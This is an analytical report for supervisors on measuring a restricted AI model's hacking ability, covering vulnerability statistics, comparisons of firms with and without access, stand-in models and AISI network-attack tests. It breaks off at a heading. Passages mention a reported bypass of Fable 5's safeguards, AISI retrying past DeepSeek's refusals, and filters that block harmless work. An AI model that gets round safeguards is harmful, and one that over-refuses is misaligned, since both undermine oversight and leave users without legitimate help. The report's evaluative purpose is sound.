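Many records and advisories credit whoever found the flaw. In mid-April the security company VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or connected products, and 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Only one was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing. Twenty-two of the 40 were Firefox flaws published in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and their credits mention "Claude" without a version. A search of credits will therefore miss many of a model's findings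 and include those of older models.

To see whether attackers have used a flaw, a supervisor can consult two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US agency CISA and a larger one from VulnCheck. Both give the date when an attack became publicly known, which may be long after it began. In these statistics, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public.

Severity scores from before and after April 2026 may not be comparable, because they may have been assigned in different ways. Since 15 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, no longer adds details to every CVE record. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has already supplied one. Scores can vary greatly depending on who assigns them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting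 to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws in Anthropic's ledger rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

### Comparing firms with and without access

The simplest test is to count the publicly recorded flaws in a firm's software before and after it got the model. Firefox's security fixes rose from 61 in February and 76 in March to 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily (2026), but Mozilla had also changed its search techniques in those months. Google's Chrome browser had 378 CVE records by mid-May, compared with 194 in the whole of 2025, and VulnCheck suspected that a mixture of Mythos and Google's own models was behind the increase.

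The catalogue was also already growing. NIST received 263 per cent more records in 2025 than in 2020, and nearly a third more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* likewise found that growth was accelerating before AI contributed much to it. A before-and-after count would therefore attribute to the model an increase that would have happened anyway.

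Economists deal with this problem by using a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. For a restricted model the procedure is:

1. List the firms that have access, and similar firms that don't.
2. Establish when access began, including any period of early access before the announcement.
3. Calculate how much the number of published flaws grew in each group.
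4. Take the growth of the firms without access as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and remove it from the growth of the firms with access.
5. Look for anything else that changed for only one group at about the same time.

The method assumes that, without the model, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, so the usual check is whether the two groups grew at similar rates before access began.

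### Mosk's study of Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) applied this method to the Mythos programme. It used 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, and 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. The firms with access are the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May.

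His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. None of them could have joined, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. The main comparison covers the six months before and the six months after the April launch.

Anthropic also bars Russian firms, and Mosk adds them in one test. The estimate hardly changes, but this is weak confirmation because the nine Russian firms published only ten flaws between them in those 12 months.

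He also compares the partners with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. These firms resemble the partners more closely, but the comparison has to end in May because some of them may have joined in the June expansion. Oracle, for example, published 67 flaws a month in April and May and about 718 a month from June to September. Whatever caused the increase, it is not safe to treat Oracle as a firm without access after May.

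Even May might be too late, because Cloudflare, one of the 26 firms, was already using the model by then. Others among the 26 may have been in the unnamed group of about 40 organisations that received access at the launch. If so, this comparison understates the effect.

The main comparison can be approximated by hand from averages in the paper:

| Published flaws per month | Six months before | Six months after | Growth |
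|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, average per firm | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| Chinese firms, all together | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.23 times |

The partners' output of published flaws grew by a factor of 3.96 and the Chinese firms' by a factor of 1.23, so the partners' growth factor was about 3.2 times as large. At the Chinese rate of growth, each partner would have published about 80 fewer flaws a month than it did. The calculation uses ratios because the average Chinese firm publishes less than one flaw a month, so subtracting its increase from the partners' would barely change the result.

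Mosk's headline estimate is lower, at 2.2 times, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The hand calculation depends heavily on Microsoft and Google, which publish far more flaws than the others, while his main regression gives every firm equal weight. A regression that gives large firms more weight produces an estimate of 3.1 times. The 2.2 figure describes the typical partner and the 3.1 figure describes the total number of flaws, so a supervisor should decide which of these it wants to measure.

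### What changed after the launch

The table gives the main results, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the standard errors in the paper. If a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

| Outcome for the partners | Compared with | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | Chinese firms | 119% more | 46% to 228% more |
| Published flaws, up to May | 26 large non-Chinese firms | 40% more | 5% fewer to 107% more |
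| High-impact flaws | Chinese firms | 151% more | 66% to 278% more |
| Time to repair reported flaws | Other non-Chinese makers | 28% shorter | 54% shorter to 13% longer |
| Reports from established outside researchers | Researchers working on Chinese code | 57% fewer | 80% to 7% fewer |
| Share exploited within one month | Chinese firms | 0.9 points lower | 1.8 to 0.1 points lower |
| Share exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | 1.2 points lower | 2.2 to 0.2 points lower |
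| Number exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | 34% fewer | 68% fewer to 38% more |

The increase in published flaws is the firmest result. With only 13 partners, ordinary statistical ranges can be too narrow, so Mosk calculated the range in 12 ways. Eleven of the 12 ranges exclude zero. The comparison with the large non-Chinese firms is much less certain, probably in part because it covers only two months after the launch. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in those months than it later became.

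Each partner published about 23 more high-impact flaws a month, which the study defines as flaws that allow damage above the median for all records. Flaws that a remote attacker could use without a password roughly doubled in number. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, even though Anthropic's own researchers had concentrated on memory errors, which automatic tests can confirm.

Mosk measured repair times using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had passed on to software makers. The partners took no longer to fix them than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which pass such fixes on to users, also kept up, with a median of one day. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed and published, where a backlog would show up first. They also don't show whether users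 installed the patches.

Outside researchers who earn money by reporting flaws had to compete with the partners' own teams. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers active in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were just as likely to remain active. Part of the decline may have begun in 2025, before the launch, and the decline applies only to researchers with credits from 2024. When newcomers are included, reports from outside each partner tripled, from about 18 to 54 a month.

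### Exploitation by attackers

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Mosk attributes this fall to dilution by the larger number of flaws published, so it is not evidence that Mythos prevented attacks. Before the launch, the partners published about 343 flaws a month, according to the sum of his figures for each firm, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these (1.9 per cent) within three months of publication. In April and May the partners published about 675 a month. With the number exploited still at about 6.5, the share drops to 1.0 per cent.

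The number of flaws exploited matters more for safety, and it did not change measurably. Mosk writes that his data rule out a doubling of attacks. That is true for flaws exploited within three months, but his one-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a doubling. He found no evidence that attackers used the extra flaws, and none yet that the partners found flaws before attackers who would otherwise have exploited them. He expects any such benefit to take time, because attackers had largely prepared the zero-days of April to September before the launch.

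Chinese firms are a poor comparison group for measuring exploitation. The first public evidence of an attack on their exploited flaws came a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the partners. A study that follows each flaw for three months will therefore miss most attacks on Chinese products. Such a study found only eight exploited Chinese flaws in the main period, against 59 at the partners.

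### Other explanations for the increase

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers as partners. They have strong security teams and AI tools of their own, so they might have published more flaws in 2026 even without the model. Mosk checked for this and found no statistically significant difference in growth between the groups before the partners got the model. When he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, the effect was close to zero. When he allowed for the partners' own long-term trend, their output still doubled, and leaving out any one partner made little difference.

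These are good checks against a gradual divergence, though the one on earlier growth is fairly weak. In one earlier month, the partners were almost 40 per cent below their February level relative to the Chinese firms, and the test still could not distinguish this from chance. These checks also would not detect something else that reached large American firms in the spring of 2026.

One such event was the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, in February. When Mosk allows for a separate jump starting that month, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 119 to 63 per cent, with a range from 3 to 158 per cent. This may overcorrect, because the adjustment also covers March, when many partners were already using Mythos. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) notes another such event, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April, which was followed by OpenAI's own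 programme for trusted partners on 7 May. Chinese firms had domestic models but could not use any of these American ones.

The partners could also have been releasing old flaws they had held back. Mosk tested this by measuring the time between reserving a flaw's identifier and publishing its record. The number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change, so all the growth came from flaws with shorter waits. This is evidence against a backlog, although a company that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only once the fix is ready, in which case even an old flaw would show a short wait.

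Disclosure rules are a more serious problem. Since 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Because the method compares only changes, a constant difference between countries doesn't bias the result, but a Chinese decision to publish less after April would bias it by making the partners' growth look larger.

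Mosk looked for signs of such a decision and found none. Chinese makers published more flaws in their own products after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46. If the authorities had silenced them, a larger share of the flaws should have come out through independent issuers, which don't need the maker's cooperation. That share stayed at just over 60 per cent. More independent researchers also received credit for flaws in Chinese products. Mosk concedes that no public data can reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

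A change unrelated to Chinese policy lowered the Chinese count. VulDB, a private service that issues many of the identifiers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. This probably enlarged the partners' apparent lead in those months.

In addition to the model, Anthropic promised the partners up to 100 million dollars in usage credits across the programme, and the companies assigned staff to run the searches and sort the results. Joining a famous programme may also have persuaded managers to take old security problems more seriously. The records of who found each flaw suggest that Mythos was not the only cause of the increase. Flaws found by the partners' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. This is the best evidence that access helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. About two fifths of the increase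 came from people outside the affected firm, most of whom presumably did not have Mythos, and the rest has no known finder.

The design therefore measures the effect of the whole access programme, and perhaps of other American AI tools that arrived at the same time. It can't isolate the model's effect, because no firms received the same money and staff with an older model. The study is more useful to a government deciding whether to seek places for its companies in such a programme than to one that wants to know how capable Mythos is.

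### Epoch AI's count

A second source confirms the increase, though it has no comparison group. The research organisation Epoch AI counts high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 large issuers. Its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 2 July, put the June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. A later update by Epoch AI (2026) gave totals of about 1,550 for June and about 2,500 for July, the latter roughly five times the pre-announcement high.

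That old record rose from about 440 to about 490 between the two publications, because issuers revise entries and severity scores after publishing them. A supervisor who wants to repeat a comparison later should keep a dated copy of the data.

Epoch AI's 21 issuers include several launch partners, as well as non-partners such as Oracle, Adobe and SAP. The count can't show how much of the increase came from access to Mythos, and Epoch AI says greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of it.

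The increase also spread well beyond the partners. Epoch AI's table for all issuers lists 8,491 high or critical records in October 2026, about five times the number a year before. From June to September the whole catalogue grew by about 11,200 records a month, and by Mosk's figures the 13 partners accounted for only about 1,900 of those. As more organisations obtain Mythos or a similar model, it will be harder to find firms that can serve as a comparison.

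### Flaws that appear late or never

A flaw usually enters the public record only after someone has confirmed the model's report and the software's maker has written and tested a fix. By early November, the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had led to only 230 CVE records. Some maintainers had shipped fixes without publishing an advisory. Anthropic also said that it and its contractors had confirmed many more bugs than they had the capacity to report.

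Delay can also hide who found a flaw. Garrity identified 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. The CVE record for such a flaw would not show that the model had found it too.

Other flaws never get a public record. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, but Mosk's figures for April and May show no published flaws for the company. A business that runs software on its own servers can often repair it without telling anyone, since its customers have nothing to install. The number of published flaws will therefore understate the model's effect, especially at firms that mainly sell online services.

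This makes the record least informative when a supervisor first needs it. On 7 April, the latest complete month in the catalogue was March, with 5,923 records in Epoch AI's table. That was well above February's 4,417, but March would not have stood out because December had reached 5,432 without Mythos. The partners' own output had nearly doubled in March, but outsiders learned only from the April announcement that many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

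Two months after the launch, the comparison with large non-Chinese firms was still consistent with no effect. Measuring exploitation takes even longer, because an analyst has to wait up to three months after a flaw's publication to see whether attackers use it. When Mosk downloaded the US database in September, 29 per cent of the partners' records from after the June expansion still lacked the product details needed to match flaws to firms. His paper appeared in November, seven months after the announcement.

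A supervisor can shorten the wait a little by preparing on the first day. It can write down which firms have access and which will serve as the comparison, save a copy of the catalogue every month, and run the same calculation each time. It can also ask software makers in its own country how many reports they have received, confirmed and not yet published. They can give these totals without describing any flaw, months before the CVE records are available.

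## Testing a model that the supervisor can use instead

Public records take months to reflect what a new model can do, but a supervisor can start testing a different model on the day of the announcement. The results can't confirm the developer's claim, though they can show how much of the announced ability attackers already have. An agency that advises hospitals and banks may need to know that first.

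### What success and failure mean

Suppose an agency gives a freely available model the source code of a mail server, and the model finds a way to skip the login check. Attackers can already use the same model to find flaws of this kind, even if another model stays restricted. The agency can warn mail server operators without waiting to learn whether Anthropic exaggerated.

If the stand-in finds nothing, the agency learns nothing about the restricted model and may not learn much about the stand-in either. In April two security companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Opus 4.6 was given one simple prompt, read the whole file and missed the flaw in all eight runs. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it divided the file into chunks, a separate copy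 worked on each, and it found the flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 had the ability to find the flaw, but Semgrep's method failed to bring it out.

A stand-in's success sets a lower bound on the restricted model's ability only if the restricted model is at least as good at the task. That assumption is less safe when the models come from different developers. GPT-5.4 did as well as Opus 4.6 on Vidoc's four other cases, yet it missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. If a French model finds a flaw, Mythos could probably find it too, but the test would show for certain only that an available model can already find it.

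### Which model to use

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. An agency can test the model without permission, and the developer can't withdraw or alter the agency's copy during the test. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research body, tests Chinese models this way. According to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, the centre runs them on its own protected infrastructure and has not negotiated special access with their developers. Attackers can download the same files, so an open-weight model's success at a task is the best evidence that the ability has spread.

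An older version of the restricted model can mislead testers badly, even if it seems a closer match. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 known flaws in which a model has two hours to turn each flaw into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 tasks and Mythos Preview in 157. An agency that used Opus 4.6's result to estimate Mythos Preview's would have underestimated it by a factor of ten, although Anthropic released the two models only about two months apart.

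Even a model's name is not enough to identify it. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later snapshot of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the later snapshot completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

The public version of a restricted model, such as Fable 5 for Mythos 5, is the substitute closest to it in underlying ability, but its filters hide much of that ability and can block harmless work. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the filters "a little too trigger-happy". *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score measured with the filters on can change, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

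A supervisor testing Fable 5 should therefore date every result and count refusals separately from failures. It should also record which model answered, since a service can pass a blocked request to a weaker model. When Fable 5 completes a task, its success is a more reliable lower bound on Mythos 5's abilities than a success by any other company's model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

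### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, is the institute's first public measurement of the gap. It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

The main test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as taking a compiled program apart or attacking a website. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched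 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

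That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. An agency that uses V4-Pro as its stand-in should assume a longer lag for multi-step attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

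The study also suggests that a small agency could afford to repeat the work. At advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying.

AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before those jumps. AISI's warning applies to adding four to seven months to April and expecting an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic forecast in May that models of that level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

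Later in July, the British and American institutes tested a stronger open-weight candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the benchmark's highest level, which requires running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

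Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the newer snapshot of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten. Little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could sometimes finish this attack, but it could not write a single complete exploit on ExploitBench. Open-weight models lag further behind in some abilities than in others, so a supervisor should measure the lag separately for each ability.

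### Turning a lag into an estimate

A supervisor can't tell from a lag in months how much more the restricted model can do without also knowing how fast ability grows. AISI measures growth with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's example figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability.

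In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Leaving out any one model gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

If the restricted model follows this trend and the stand-in trails it by a known number of months, the restricted model's horizon is longer by a factor of

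2^(lag / doubling time)

A lag of four months gives 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, and a lag of seven months gives 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8. If the stand-in can reliably do tasks that take an expert one hour, the restricted model should be able to do tasks that take an expert about 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes.

The result depends on the doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus is a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts.

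| Doubling time | Source | Factor at a 4-month lag | Factor at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | AISI, lowest February value | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

All these figures are wrong if the restricted model is well above the trend, as Mythos Preview was. It appeared about two months after Opus 4.6, so the formula, with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, predicts a horizon only about 1.3 times as long. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the institute could not determine the limit of the model's ability. It also didn't know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

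Developers restrict models they consider unusually capable, so restricted models are the most likely to exceed the trend. The estimate is therefore more useful to a supervisor as a minimum for planning than as the expected value. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable, but recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the gap may be wider for an attacker with more money.

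### ENISA's tests of Mistral and Chinese models

ENISA does not appear to have published results from the tests of Mistral's models that ECO reported in October, so outsiders can't tell how well the models did or how close they come to Mythos.

The only public hint about the gap comes from a dissatisfied customer, Christian Kroll, who runs the German search engine company Ecosia. He described Mistral's models as a year behind the competition, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. He was explaining why Ecosia had switched to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and was not talking about hacking. If Mistral's models were also a year behind in hacking, the formula would give a factor of almost six.

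ENISA is also testing several Chinese open-weight models as stand-ins. Unlike most agencies, it has Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra as well, so it could run the same tasks on all of them and measure the gap directly instead of relying on the borrowed lag and doubling time. It could then use the stand-ins to better estimate the abilities of Mythos 5.1, which it did not have in September, though it would still have to assume how much Anthropic had improved the model. The European Commission has assigned ENISA and the JRC to build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments, which would suit such a comparison.

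### Giving public models the flawed code

Anthropic had published details of a few repaired flaws in April, and outsiders soon tested whether models that anyone could use would find them. The most widely cited test came from Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models a single function from the operating system FreeBSD. The function copies login data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking that the data will fit. All eight models detected the problem, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how a computer compares very large numbers, was much harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

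A reader then gave one of these models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check on seven models and published the result. Only one recognised the repair every time, and four never did. Most of the models had explained the real flaw correctly, but a warning is of little use if the model also gives it for code without the flaw.

Choosing the passage in advance removes most of the difficulty. A model might always flag the one flawed function in a program of 10,000, but also flag 5 per cent of the others. It would get a perfect score if shown only the flawed function. Run on the whole program, it would also raise about 500 false alarms, and somebody would have to check every function it flagged. A flaw may also depend on code elsewhere. The FreeBSD function is dangerous because another part of the system accepts up to 400 bytes of login data.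 Fort's prompt told the models that the length of the data came from the network, which a model searching alone would have had to work out.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the selection helps. It ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, and they named the right function as their main finding in only two of the 40 runs. When given only the function, the three American models recognised the problem in all 24 of their runs. Searching a whole operating system should be harder still, because a single file is a tiny part of it.

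Vidoc's test was somewhat closer to real work, because the models received a file and had to decide how to divide it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and another in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, for less than $30 per file. On flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both models only partly succeeded. Vidoc's conclusion that public models "can already achieve much the same results" is too strong, because Vidoc supplied the right files, didn't report how many false alarms there were and didn't try to build Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit.

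Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, which leaves too little room for the whole attack. None of them proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting the attack across 15 requests. Several suggested shorter attacks, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that Mythos is probably very capable, but argues that Anthropic overstated how exclusive Mythos's ability to find flaws was.

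These tests do show that cheap models can help someone who already knows roughly where to look. Attackers can get that knowledge from a patch by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code may then be enough to start an attack on people who haven't installed the update. A supervisor can use this evidence alone to press firms to install updates faster, whatever Mythos turns out to do.

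### The demonstration behind the June shutdown

Anthropic itself pointed to other models as stand-ins when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users in June. InfoQ (2026) reports that the warning about a way around Fable 5's safeguards came from Amazon's security team. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic added that the level of ability shown was widely available, including from GPT-5.5.

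If that is right, the demonstration did not reveal a new danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and in its statement it did not identify the flaws or say how often the other models had found them. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and Anthropic only believed that the report it had reviewed was the basis for the order. A foreign agency with GPT-5.5 and the code from the demonstration could have checked Anthropic's comparison, but it could not have learned whether the same bypass would expose worse flaws in other code, because that test required Fable 5, which Anthropic had just switched off.

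## Relying on a body or firm that has access

A supervisor without access can learn about the restricted model itself, rather than a stand-in, from someone who has run it. AISI and CAISI published results for Mythos Preview in 2026, and academics published benchmark scores for it. Each result describes one version of the model under particular conditions. A supervisor needs to know those conditions, and whether the tester was free to report what it saw, before using the result to advise hospitals or banks.

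### What to ask the tester

The questions for a developer about version, safeguards, budget, runs and human help also apply to an outside tester. The supervisor should also ask what the model was attacking, since success against a practice network is little evidence of how the model would do against a bank whose staff watch for intruders day and night. To judge the tester's independence, the supervisor should ask who operated the model, who paid for the test, and whether the developer could edit the report.

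Second-hand accounts often get such details wrong. ExploitBench, the benchmark that divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, has a variant in which the model receives extra prompts if it stops early or nears its limit. The Decoder described these prompts as occasional human hints, but according to Cheng and colleagues, the testing program sends them automatically, so no expert guided the model.

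The organisation that publishes a benchmark may not be the one that runs the models on it. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to the academics behind the benchmark, who verified them. The scoring is hard to cheat, because a program replays each advanced exploit several times with the computer's memory arranged differently each time. But the academics can't tell from the transcripts whether Anthropic left out other runs. There is no sign that it did, but a supervisor should treat these scores as Anthropic's own results, checked by outsiders.

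Who pays the tester matters most when the tester is a company. Gray Swan (2026), a security firm that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker of model risks on 1 December. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These are good terms, but AI developers are still its customers, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA, a partner in Project Glasswing. Some other Glasswing partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they may gain from reports of more dangerous attackers.

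Government testers depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies, which it renegotiated in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A tester that wants access to the next model has some reason to avoid a dispute over the current one. A developer may fairly ask to see a report in advance and remove details that would help attackers. The report would be much less useful if the developer could also change its conclusions, so a supervisor should ask for a list of all the changes the developer requested.

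### AISI's tests in April and May

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises had four levels of difficulty, and Mythos Preview made five attempts at each. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two easier levels and up to 50 million at the two harder ones.

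Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at the expert exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI called these results a continued improvement and used the word "significant" only for the second kind of test. AISI did not say how many expert exercises there were, so outsiders can't work out how precise the 73 per cent is. Five attempts at the same exercise are also weaker evidence of the model's general ability than single attempts at five different ones.

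The second kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 under the same conditions. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

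The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, where the task was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that system, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May AISI reported that a later snapshot of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview.

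Neither network had active defenders or the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started inside the network, so the tests did not cover breaking in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to them. That is a fairly direct warning for a regional hospital with old software and no security team. A large bank can learn much less from it. AISI said it would build test networks with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

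### How much three in ten and six in ten differ

Ten runs are too few to conclude that the later snapshot was twice as good, because another ten with the same model could easily have given a different count. A confidence interval shows how wide the uncertainty is. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would include the true success rate in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments.

The Wilson interval suits small numbers of runs. If p is the share of successes in n runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, its limits are

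(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks fails when the observed success rate is at or near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model fails all ten runs, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

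| Model | Network | Complete attacks | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later snapshot | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later snapshot | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31 to 60 per cent. Both versions could have a true success rate of 45 per cent, for instance, with the first a little unlucky and the second a little lucky. The true rates could also be 15 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second.

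Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method gives a range from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. If the versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time.

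The later snapshot was probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do, but the data don't show how much better. A supervisor can report that the later version did better in AISI's tests, but shouldn't tell ministers that the danger doubled in a month.

The exact success rate hardly matters for some decisions. If an attacker can make five independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. At 11 per cent per attempt, the bottom of the interval, it is still about 44 per cent. An attacker may not get five attempts, since the first failure may alert someone, but a hospital that would not notice failed attempts should prepare for the attack at either rate.

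### CAISI's scores

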